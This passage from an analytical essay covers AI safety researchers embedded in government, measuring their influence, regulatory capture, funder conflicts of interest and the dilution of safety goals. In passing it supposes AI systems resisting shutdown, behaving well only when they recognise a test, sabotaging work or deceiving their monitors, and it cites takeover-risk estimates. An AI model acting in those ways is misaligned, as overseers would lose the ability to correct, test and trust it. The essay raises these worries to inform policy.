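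When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt more of the successful messages, the employees ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. Researchers who join an agency usually expect to contribute stronger evidence.

### What happens when the government changes?

How long a researcher stays, and how well she works, depend partly on politics. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched American federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees, who made up about 0.24% of the workforce, changed with the president's party and could lose their jobs at any time. The party balance of the career civil service hardly moved when a new president arrived. So the officials with the largest budgets were also the easiest to remove, and a safety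 researcher who wants to outlast a president would do better in a career post. (She would still have to get through probation, which nearly everyone at the US institute was on in early 2025.)

This stability means that many officials work for leaders they disagree with. Spenkuch and colleagues studied more than 15,000 procurement officers, comparing each officer's contracts when their own party held the White House with their contracts when it didn't. Under the other party, cost overruns rose by about 1% of a contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large, complicated contracts. In surveys, federal employees also reported putting in less effort and feeling less attached to their organisation's mission when the other party was in power.

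If disagreement made the adviser in the estimate 6% less effective, she would achieve about 3.8 units in the post, only slightly less than the original 4. The loss is probably larger in AI safety. A procurement officer who dislikes the president still has contracts to supervise, but a specialist in loss of control whose managers want faster deployment may have little work she considers worthwhile. An official's party is also only a rough guide to their views on AI, and the personnel records left out staff in some sensitive departments, including Defense.

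Staying in the job has some value in itself. In the American cities, the adoption rate was 33% if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% if they had left, although staff retention predicted adoption much less strongly than existing letters did. A fellow whose year ends before the agency acts leaves her idea in the group with the lower rate. *counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a forum post about choosing jobs, argues that some demanding jobs lose people quickly and that someone who stayed for several years could do them much better. It also warns that a job nobody else wants may damage the health of whoever takes it.

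### Researchers embedded in health services

Health services have placed researchers in hospitals, agencies and local councils since at least the 1990s, so their experience should show how much difference it makes. *The implementation of embedded researchers in policy, public services, and commercial settings* (Kneale, Stansfield and colleagues, 2024) found 229 evaluations of embedded-researcher schemes, more than half of them in health. Most of the researchers kept a link with a university or research body, as someone on loan from METR to a federal agency would.

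Only two of the 229 evaluations were randomised trials, and one tested a weak form of embedding that paired social work students with their instructors. Another six used quasi-experimental methods, which try to construct a comparison without random assignment. More than half of the evaluations drew on the embedded researchers' own reflections. An earlier review, *The role of embedded research in quality improvement* (Vindrola-Padros, Pape and colleagues, 2016), covers 17 articles and lists the benefits and difficulties that people perceived. Researchers valued their access to staff and to informal practices, and some worried about restrictions on publishing. This is useful to someone about to start such a job, but it can't show whether the host will make better decisions.

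*Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* (Williamson, Barker and colleagues, 2019) reports the only serious randomised test inside policy agencies. Six health agencies in Sydney each received a year of staff training, feedback for leaders and meetings with researchers, starting in random order. Staff confidence in using research rose by about 1.6 points on a 35-point scale, and agencies set up more systems to support research, but overall use of research did not clearly increase.

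The only kind of research use that rose was "tactical", in which staff cite research to persuade others. Officials may have learned to use research to justify decisions they had already made, though Williamson and colleagues argue that staff also have to persuade their superiors to accept good ideas. The trial included only six agencies, so it could easily have missed a large effect. It also tested a whole programme, so it can't show what a single embedded person would add.

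The Sydney agencies are more like a labour ministry or competition authority than like AISI, where much of the staff already does research. A safety researcher who joins such a ministry will probably see her colleagues' confidence improve before their decisions do. Health services can count the patients who recover, and she has no equivalent measure. If health services still can't tell how much difference an embedded researcher makes, AI agencies are unlikely to find out soon.

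### Who gets the credit?

*The Story of a Lucky Economist* (2017), a blog post by an economist at an American federal agency, gives an insider's estimate of his own effect. He was helping to draft a rule that Congress had ordered, and he suggested exempting more small businesses. Past rules had usually exempted firms with annual sales below $250,000 to $1 million. His colleagues settled on $10 million, which he calculates saved firms about $150 million a year compared with a limit of $1 million. At the usual American value of $10 million per life, he counts this as 15 lives a year, or 450 over 30 years. He then subtracts 50 because the exemption slightly raised the risk of a rare disaster.

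Commenters objected that firms would not spend the savings on keeping people alive. The economist replied that people trade off money against safety at roughly that rate, so he had given them something they valued as much as 400 lives.

A bigger problem is that about a dozen people drafted the rule. The economist credits himself with the whole saving, and a lawyer who found a way to defend the new limit in court could do the same. If all twelve did, they would claim 4,800 lives for a saving of 400. Each might be right if the change needed all of them, so the counterfactual effects of individual team members can't be added together. He also assumes that nobody would have replaced him. Had he been away, the agency would probably have sent another economist, who might have suggested the same limit. He does admit that a government economist's impact is "extremely high-variance" and that he doesn't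 expect to have this much impact again.

One researcher's part in an AI policy success is hard to measure because many people and events contribute to it. AISI, company leaders, other heads of government and that month's cyberattacks all contributed something to Andy Burnham's announcement in November 2026. Most advice is also private, and an adviser who boasts of changing a minister's mind may not be asked again. If a precaution works, the disaster doesn't happen, and nobody can be sure it would have happened without the precaution.

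Embedded researchers can find it hard to identify their own effect. In *The role of embedded public health researchers in local government* (2026), Dowling, Barnes and colleagues, five researchers who had worked in or alongside English councils, interviewed one another about that work. One recalled having no clear objectives to meet, and another sometimes found it hard to answer the question "what is my contribution there?"

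Placement programmes track the outcomes they can easily observe. Horizon, for example, publishes how many fellows it has placed and what they did next, but this doesn't show whether a fellow changed a decision. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Brazil, an evaluator would have to compare about 360 decisions made with an embedded adviser and 360 made without one. Most governments would probably need decades to make that many important decisions about frontier models.

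### What a placement programme could measure

A programme could still learn much more than it does now, and could start by keeping a dated record of the researcher's advice. Before speaking to her managers, she would write down what the agency is about to do, what she will recommend and how likely she thinks they are to agree. Someone outside her chain of command, who for classified work could be the agency's inspector general, would keep the entry sealed, for years if necessary. An assessor would later compare the entry with the final decision and ask the officials what had changed their minds. She would have to record all her advice, including the advice that failed, so that the assessor could work out what share succeeded.

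An assessor could also look for the researcher's influence in successive drafts of an AI testing standard, much as *How was research engaged with and used* examines how staff at the six Sydney agencies used research in 131 policy documents. But a policy document can take more than a year to write, and Williamson and colleagues found that this made documents an unreliable measure over a short period. For a one-year fellowship, which needs earlier signs, Dowling and colleagues suggest several, such as whether co-workers come to the researcher directly for advice and start to question their own evidence. Those signs show that she has earned some trust, which she needs before she can change anything important.

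Programmes also know which applicants they nearly chose. If Horizon followed its closest runners-up for two years, it would learn something about two terms in the estimate, because the runners-up are the next-best appointees and their careers suggest what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. With about 35 fellows a year, the comparison would be rough, but it would cost little more than a survey.

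A funder with many hosts could choose at random which ones get a researcher first. *Embedding Researchers into Local Government Public Health Teams* describes an English scheme that placed researchers in 23 council settings. Two started in 2020, and most of the rest in spring 2021. If the start dates had been set at random, the councils still waiting would have served as a control group for a few months.

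Measuring fellows' impact could do some damage. If a programme ranked its fellows by the number of decisions they had changed, they would have a reason to push for small, visible edits and to claim credit for other people's ideas. Dowling and colleagues warn evaluators not to harm the relationships that embedded researchers work hard to build. An assessor could reduce the danger by publishing results only for the whole programme and showing no individual results to fellows' managers.

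## Who might capture an embedded researcher, or be captured by one?

An embedded researcher who changes many decisions can still do harm if she changes them to favour a company or a funder. Some critics expect AI companies to win her over. Others think she belongs to a well-funded network of safety advocates that has already won over the government.

Both accusations are about capture, which takes more than friendly contact. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. By that definition, a company has not captured a tester who has dinner with its staff every week but then advises against releasing its model. A foolish rule that no company wanted isn't capture either. Wei and colleagues add that regulators need some contact with industry, because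 companies know things that nobody else does.

### Favours, information and friendship

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of capture, officials give established companies what they want, often rules that keep out new competitors, and get something in return. *Regulatory Capture* (2026), an online essay, describes a crude form of this exchange at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw US offshore drilling and accepted meals, gifts and sometimes illegal payments from the companies it regulated. A federal investigation established this after the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers. The Obama administration then abolished the agency.

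An AI company can influence a government tester without gifts or an explicit bargain. Suppose the tester works at an institute that, like AISI, can examine a model only if the company agrees to lend it. She used to work at the company, and several of her friends still do. The company can lend her its next model early if her last report was gentle, or only two days before release if it was harsh. She can return the favour by choosing milder wording.

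The company could also mislead her without offering her any favours, because she depends on it for information. It decides which version of the model she sees, for how long, and with which internal records. If she gets ten days and no logs from the company's engineers, she may honestly report that she found no sign of sabotage, even if the logs contain many.

Another kind is cultural capture, in which officials come to share the outlook of the people they deal with. For example, a former colleague at an AI company might call an official to explain that an alarming transcript came from a bug his team has since fixed. She believes him because he was careful when they shared an office, and she is probably right to, but she would have asked a stranger for proof. After a year of such calls, she may no longer ask whether a launch should go ahead, only what the company must fix first.

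A defence against one of these problems may do nothing about the others. A ban on gifts won't get her the logs, and if a law does, she may still trust her friend's explanation of them.

An embedded researcher can also capture her host. If she is the only AI specialist in a labour ministry, she chooses which papers the minister reads, and nobody there can tell whether she exaggerates the danger when she summarises them. The ministry depends on her as much as the tester depended on the company.

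### What 17 policy experts saw

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which kinds of influence companies were using. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were with congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees worked in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

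| Channel | How companies use it | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and measures and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or equip the researchers officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold awkward facts and release flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical skill or fame | 7 |
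| Media capture | Influence how journalists cover AI | 7 |

The counts show how many interviews named a channel as important, not how often it changed a policy. The list may have prompted some answers, and the sample was not random. Still, agenda-setting may well be the most important channel. When companies publish their own safety policies, officials tend to use them as the starting point for rules. A safety researcher on the staff might notice that a company's preferred measure of safety is a poor one, but she might also have helped to invent that measure in her last job.

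One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, said companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. The staffer also thought technical staff in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because technical staff catch unworkable ideas, or because they have absorbed the industry's view of what is workable. Supporters of embedding usually assume the first explanation.

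Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Most feared that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed Stigler's classic worry that companies would use regulation against competitors.

Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) centres on that worry. It argues that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and that AI safety has enormous potential for this. The law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three of Metcalf's reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

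Safety researchers may, in good faith, help companies turn regulation to their advantage. Economists tell a story about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported for moral reasons and bootleggers supported because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. An embedded researcher who drafts a licensing rule to prevent a catastrophe could end up protecting the companies that can most easily afford the licence.

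Whether a licensing rule shuts out newcomers depends on which companies it covers. One of Wei's interviewees thought the idea of a regulatory barrier made little sense when training a leading model can cost a billion dollars, since few newcomers could compete anyway. That is a fair reply if the rule covers only such models, but not if it also covers a start-up that adapts an existing model for hospitals. Whoever drafts the rule should therefore ask who would pay for the licence as well as what it would prevent.

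### Who pays for university research?

Companies can still influence a researcher who moves to a university. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes company-sponsored doctoral programmes, joint grant schemes, and dual appointments in which scholars draw a high company salary while publishing under a university's name. Companies also sponsor the main academic conferences on the harms of algorithms. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues about asking a group of people at one of these conferences, who were very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large percentage had.

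Academics who study large AI models also often depend on a company for computing power or cooperation, which favours research that is useful to the company. This usually constrains academics who want to test whether AI models deceive their monitors, but not an economist like Charles Jones, whose model of extinction risk needs only algebra.

Readers may not know about these ties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by 17 authors, advised governments on how to use evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that five of the 17 had company affiliations that the 2024 paper did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI start-ups. Their advice could have been sound, but an official who thought it came from disinterested academics would have given it too much weight.

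Birhane and colleagues think policymakers should treat corporate capture as an emergency. They list 27 ways it can happen and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Those articles covered the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and three international AI summits, according to the AI Accountability Lab's research summary, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Lobbyists are especially busy at such times, so the count is a poor guide to what happens at other times. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is useful for recognising attempts at influence, but Wei and colleagues rightly warn against declaring that the attempts have succeeded.

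### Does the next job make officials softer?

Officials who hope to join a company have a reason to please it. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital affairs minister known for criticising the technology industry. After leaving government, he joined the AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act.

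Single cases like this prove little, and research on other professions is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them. But at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who later took private jobs had been associated with tougher enforcement.

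Both results make sense if people try to impress their next employer, because employers value different things. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that hardly anyone outside the case will read, so a favour is easy to grant and hard to spot. A securities lawyer fights in public against skilled opponents, so a law firm hiring a litigator will prefer one who beat its clients to one who treated them leniently.

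An AI tester could resemble either of them, and much depends on whether her agency publishes. If she breaks a model's safeguards and AISI reports it, every company with a red team can see how good she is. If the findings stay private, as most of the American centre's now do, the main outsiders who see her work are the staff of the company she tested. The halt in publication may therefore have given American testers a reason to be gentler. (This is a guess, since neither study looked at AI.)

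Even when a report is public, only some kinds of toughness make companies more likely to hire the researcher who wrote it. Companies need people who can find fixable flaws, and have less need of someone who advised the government that their model should not exist.

### The charge against the funders

In October 2023 critics made the opposite accusation, that embedded researchers were capturing the institutions that hosted them. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

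Politico also described the foundation's ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had a senior staff member on Anthropic's board. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing advanced AI, employed a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. His spokesperson said the senator made his own decisions, but would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

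Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences would entrench a few large companies and that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

In response to Politico's accusations, Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it was misguided to think money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

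Horizon says it does not screen for belief, but Open Philanthropy had said, in a document last updated in August 2022, that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity. Horizon has since placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, which an organisation trying to place only believers would presumably have wanted to avoid.

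In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, made the same charge in letters to federal agencies. He was concerned that AI experts on loan to the government were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations’ funders and not the American people", and he named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were using the arrangement to pursue an anti-competitive agenda from inside the Biden administration.

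The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) adds evidence from records released under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny, founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. While there, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET on a staff loan to work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the center's funding. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such limits.

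Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and took direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He pointed out that Trump had used the same loan scheme to hire AI experts. The Examiner asked RAND, which Matheny now runs, for comment and reported no reply. RAND had answered a related complaint in 2023, when Matheny joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic, by telling Politico through a spokesperson that it had reviewed the role for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest in the company.

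The records show that Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary during the loan and the government reimbursed it every month. That weakens the charge in one respect, because taxpayers ultimately paid for his work. Critics have a stronger case about Horizon's fellows, who are paid with private money while they work for public officials.

The complaint has since spread beyond Washington. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed had found close ties between the panel and donors who financed the companies it assessed.

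### Shared beliefs or instructions?

Politico documented money, jobs and friendships, and the Examiner's records show how Buchanan came to be hired, but neither shows that funders gave anyone instructions. To show that, a critic would need something like a grant that depended on a fellow's advice, or an official who changed position when a funder's interests changed. The Examiner concedes that Buchanan's and Matheny's ties to CSET do not mean that CSET's donors dictated their opinions.

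A funder may not need to give instructions. One of Wei's interviewees said that companies can support people who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view", and a foundation can do the same. Even if every fellow were sincere and independent, Washington would still have more staff who worry about catastrophic risks from AI than if Moskovitz had spent his money on malaria. Voters can reasonably object to that, but their objection is to rich people's influence on politics in general, and it would apply equally to a foundation that placed experts on bias.

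Belief and financial interest are easiest to tell apart when they conflict. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent some policy groups a proposal to license advanced AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny later recommended licensing to Congress too. Critics thought Anthropic would be among the main winners. Yet that June Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". If the network was working for Anthropic, it was pushing a policy that a founder of the company said he didn't want. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did support licensing.)

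Export controls are a much worse test, because someone who feared Chinese military AI and someone who owned shares in Anthropic could both support them. The dates are at least as consistent with Buchanan and Anthropic sharing a belief as with one doing the other a favour. Anthropic was only just raising its first funding when Buchanan joined the White House, and it wrote to the Trump administration about four years later.

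Alstott had also asked recipients to keep his proposal and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft was not final, which is a normal reason. But people who believe they are acting in the public interest especially need to show the public what they propose, because outsiders can't inspect their motives.

In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The transfer removes the suspicion that he wants to get richer, but some conflict remains, because the charity will have more to spend on its causes, including AI safety, if Anthropic prospers. A researcher whose next grant may come from that charity therefore has a small reason to hope that Anthropic does well, even if she owns no shares.

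### Paul Christiano's two roles

The clearest current conflict involves Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose appointment to the US AI Safety Institute alarmed some NIST staff in 2024. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. According to the foundation's announcement, he also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. Sam Altman had left that committee two years earlier (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*).

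Reports differ on Christiano's roles. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also has a seat on the company's board, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. Axios also wrote that he "served" as a senior adviser at the American testing centre, which suggests he had left. The foundation used the present tense and promised in a footnote that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so he had probably not resigned.

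The recusal prevents the most obvious abuses. Christiano can't tone down a government report on OpenAI's next model. It makes sense that the recusal covers every company's models, because an unusually harsh report on an Anthropic model would help OpenAI almost as much.

The promise leaves several conflicts unresolved. It is unclear whether it covers general standards that would apply to OpenAI along with everyone else, such as one for testing whether models sabotage safety research. Christiano will also go into OpenAI committee meetings knowing how the centre tests models, and he may know things that rival companies shared in confidence. His government colleagues will be testing models from a company whose safety arrangements he helps to oversee, and some of them may find it awkward to report that those arrangements failed.

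The foundation did not explain who would enforce the recusal. The recusal also keeps Christiano from evaluating advanced models, which was a large part of his work for the government, so an already small centre has lost one of the world's best-known alignment researchers for its main task. He can still advise on research or recruitment, but the government would probably lose little by asking him to choose.

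There is no sign so far that OpenAI has softened Christiano's opinions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he said AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now". The 10% in that title may not measure quite the same thing as his earlier 4%, but he had not become less worried.

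That is good evidence against a simple exchange of favours. It is weaker evidence against cultural capture, which would be more likely to appear in a private meeting, when a committee of people Christiano respects decides whether a particular delay is necessary. He wants the world to judge AI companies by results that outsiders can verify. In the United States, the public body best placed to verify them has mostly stopped publishing, and he has had to withdraw from its evaluations.

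### Would the usual remedies work?

Reformers commonly propose four remedies, and none of them would deal with every kind of conflict.

| Remedy | Tester who hopes for a company job | Fellow on a private salary | Christiano's two roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Delays her reward | Little effect | No effect until he leaves government |
| Disclosure | Warns readers of her reports | Shows who pays | Already done, in part |
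| Public funding of posts | Little effect | Ends the private salary | No effect |
| Independent accreditation | Tests her competence and checks her interests | No effect | Could bar him from evaluations, as his recusal already does |

**Cooling-off periods** stop officials from joining a company they dealt with until some time after they leave government. Wei and colleagues recommend stricter rules on later jobs and better enforcement, but warn that governments also need people who know the industry. A researcher who could earn $1 million a year at a company might spend two years in government at $163,000 a year. If she then has to wait a year in another job at the same government-level salary, the wait costs her $837,000, more than two and a half times her total government pay. The prospect of such a loss would deter many people in her position from applying.

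A narrower rule could bar her only from companies whose models she had tested. But a good tester at a national institute will have tested models from nearly all the leading companies, so the rule would soon bar her from nearly all of them. The government could instead keep paying her old salary for the six months she waits. That would cost about $82,000, which is cheap if the alternative is a compromised evaluation. But if AI testers behave like the securities lawyers, the rule would still weaken one of their reasons to be tough.

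**Disclosure** is easier, and it would have solved most of the problem with the 2024 policy paper. Most of Wei's interviewees doubted disclosure would be enough to curb company influence, although one thought strictly enforced American lobbying laws had worked. Officials also have to understand what people disclose, and another interviewee said government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to review conflicts of interest properly.

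Some of the most important ties would never appear on an ethics form. Politico found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had once shared a home with Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president. These forms normally ask about a spouse, but hardly any official would think to declare a former roommate.

Public funding would answer the strongest complaint about Horizon's fellows. Paying 35 fellows $130,000 each plus $17,000 in benefits would cost about $5.1 million a year. That is a trivial sum for Congress, though it is half of what the American testing centre receives, according to the Associated Press. Zwetsloot told Politico he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. But a public programme would still recruit from the same small group of people, many of whom met through the same conferences and grants.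 Buchanan's case suggests that critics would still object to those connections if taxpayers paid the fellows.

Public money could do more to make university researchers independent of AI developers. Wei and colleagues suggest giving academics independent funding and access to computing power, so that they could test a large model without first asking its developer for help. Companies could still refuse to share unreleased models.

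**Independent accreditation** would have an outside body certify that evaluators are competent and have no stake in the result. It matters most if governments leave much of the testing to private firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours private governance partly because companies could capture a central regulator. But companies can capture private bodies too. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a stronger reason to please it than most civil servants do. One of Wei's interviewees also noted that auditors and companies already attend the same events.

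It would help if the accrediting body also assigned an evaluator to each model and paid the fee from a fund that all developers contributed to. A company could then no longer choose a friendly tester or drop a hostile one. Deciding how independent an evaluator must be is harder. If the rules exclude anyone who has recently worked for an AI company, very few people will qualify. In Europe that could reduce outside testing, because the EU's Code of Practice lets a company skip it if the company has looked early enough and found nobody qualified.

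Cultural capture is the hardest to prevent, and many of Wei's interviewees thought that targeted measures against it would fail. They did suggest some modest steps, such as warning officials about it and hiring people from different backgrounds. An institute could mix backgrounds in every evaluation by pairing the researcher who used to work at the company with, say, an aviation safety engineer who has never met anyone there. The engineer could then ask for the logs if a friend of the researcher at the company tried to explain away a transcript.

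## Does the safety agenda survive inside an institution?

An embedded researcher can stay independent of companies and funders and still stop working on the problem that made her join. A safety goal can become diluted as people reword it to suit the host institution. This dilution doesn't require outside pressure. It usually happens through a series of sensible decisions, many of them the researcher's own.

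Suppose an alignment researcher joins an energy ministry because she fears that AI systems running the electricity grid may one day resist being switched off. Her colleagues have never discussed this, so her first memo is about "operational resilience", which already has a team and a budget, and people read it. Over the next few months she fixes a procurement contract and explains a cyberattack to the minister, and her colleagues begin to trust her. They bring her their own problems, such as whether AI can forecast demand or shorten the queue for grid connections, and because she answers well, they bring her more.

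By her second year, the researcher spends most of her time on forecasting. She still believes that an AI system might resist shutdown, but she is waiting for a good moment to say so, and the longer she waits, the odder it would seem to bring it up. When she leaves, her successor finds nothing about shutdown in the files.

Even groups that don't answer to a minister sometimes leave risks out of what they tell officials. A co-founder of CeSIA, a French nonprofit that advises governments on AI safety, has described a joint submission that about ten organisations wrote for an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, yet their text named no specific risk, not even cyberattack, because they feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would ignore the rest. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own version. It had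 also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which the co-founder now regrets.

Safety agendas have a longer record of being diluted inside AI companies. In *What just happened?*, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 remembers a colleague presenting WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, as an alignment project because a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers worked on it, and ChatGPT, by this account, inherited much of its code. The essay blames a style of reasoning in which people consider so many possible futures that they can nearly always find one where the work their employer wants also makes AI safer. The researcher also admits to once voting down a critical forum post, probably out of fear that it would alienate OpenAI. The temptation is weaker in a ministry, which has no product to launch and pays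 far less, but a civil servant can still use the same reasoning to decide that forecasting electricity demand is safety work.

### Telling translation from loss

Researchers often have to reword a concern to get anything done, since few ministries have a budget line for misalignment. An observer can check whether the goal has survived by imagining the AI system the researcher originally feared and asking whether the rule she helped write would allow it.

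| Original worry | Wording that keeps it | Wording that loses it |
|---|---|---|
| The system may resist shutdown | Staff must stop the system in a live exercise every year | The supplier must have a shutdown policy |
| The system may behave well only in tests | The supplier must report how often the system recognised a test | The supplier must report test results |
| AI may speed up research until people cannot check it | The company must report how much research AI does and who reviews it | The company must report productivity gains from AI |

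A safety researcher is probably still pursuing her goal if she raises shutdown when nobody has asked about it. If she never loses an argument, she may be proposing only what her colleagues already wanted. A dated record of her advice would show when she last mentioned her original worry.

An institution's name is a poor guide, since AISI went on studying loss of control after it dropped "Safety" from its title.

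### Should "safety" also cover bias?

A goal can also weaken because people add to it. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, March 2024) described how the term had grown to include everything from human extinction to the diversity of AI-generated pictures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction, wanted separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. Someone who had attended a meeting of a White House advisory committee worried that if work on bioweapons shared a label with content moderation, conservatives might dismiss both as "woke AI".

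Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the term safety had always been broad and that the British institute was trying to narrow it. She added that several of the broader concerns, such as teenagers' mental health and fraud against older people, had support in both parties.

Later events partly support those who worried that a broad meaning of "safety" would attract partisan enemies, because the Trump administration complained of censorship when it dropped the word from the American institute's name. But a narrow meaning attracts them too. When Senator Ted Cruz complained about AI experts on loan to the government, he was targeting donors best known for worrying about catastrophe, and his complaint had nothing to do with diversity.

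Narrowing the safety agenda also loses allies. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm that AI already does. People who care mainly about present harm have little reason to defend an institute that ignores it. An embedded researcher can avoid some of this trouble by saying "loss of control" when she means that, and leaving others to argue over the word "safety".

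### The case for quiet advice

CeSIA's co-founder started a debate in mid-2026 by arguing that the safety field undervalues private work with officials. In France, he wrote, the president and a few advisers largely decide AI policy, so he would rather brief the two or three people who matter than try to persuade parliament. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private, mostly memos and letters, each written for one policymaker.

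He used to arrive at meetings with an urgent message and deliver it whatever the official wanted to discuss, an approach he calls the bazooka. It may work on a parliament with hundreds of members, but it is risky when three or four officials decide and all know each other. He now prefers to find out what an official is working on that month and help with it. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to CeSIA's real concern. By working this way, CeSIA helped add questions about whistleblower protection and thresholds for severe risk to a form that AI companies answer under a G7 scheme, the Hiroshima process.

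The researcher in the energy ministry followed much the same route and lost her purpose. The co-founder acknowledges this danger. He says an adviser must at some point explain what she really believes or risk becoming a sycophant, but he doesn't say when, and an adviser who enjoys being useful can always put it off.

The co-founder measures success partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. He reports an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at almost all mental work). Alfour argues that officials quote language that was already politically acceptable, so a high count suggests that the institution has shaped the adviser rather than the reverse. The co-founder's own account gives this argument some support, since he says a helpful memo often assures an official that a phrase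 is safe to use by pointing to another official document that already contains it. The whistleblower questions are better evidence of influence because he says they were a new suggestion. A fairer count would leave out anything that officials could have copied from elsewhere.

A commenter who works in the same French policy circles worried instead that outsiders cannot correct a bad private memo, whereas a bad public paper attracts critics. If the memo irritates one of the few officials who matter, every other safety group may lose access without learning why. He still supported inside work, but he wanted advisers to say plainly what they think and give their reasons, so that their standing depends on being right rather than convenient. He also doubted that CeSIA had contributed much to the successes in the co-founder's essay. The co-founder then edited the essay to say that CeSIA had been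 absent from most of the rooms where those decisions were made, a correction that a private memo would probably not have received.

Access can also disappear when a government changes, as the co-founder concedes. Contacts in one president's office may be useless after an election, whereas a parliament's views change more slowly and a law stays in force until repealed. An embedded civil servant normally outlasts her minister, but she may have to start again with the next one.

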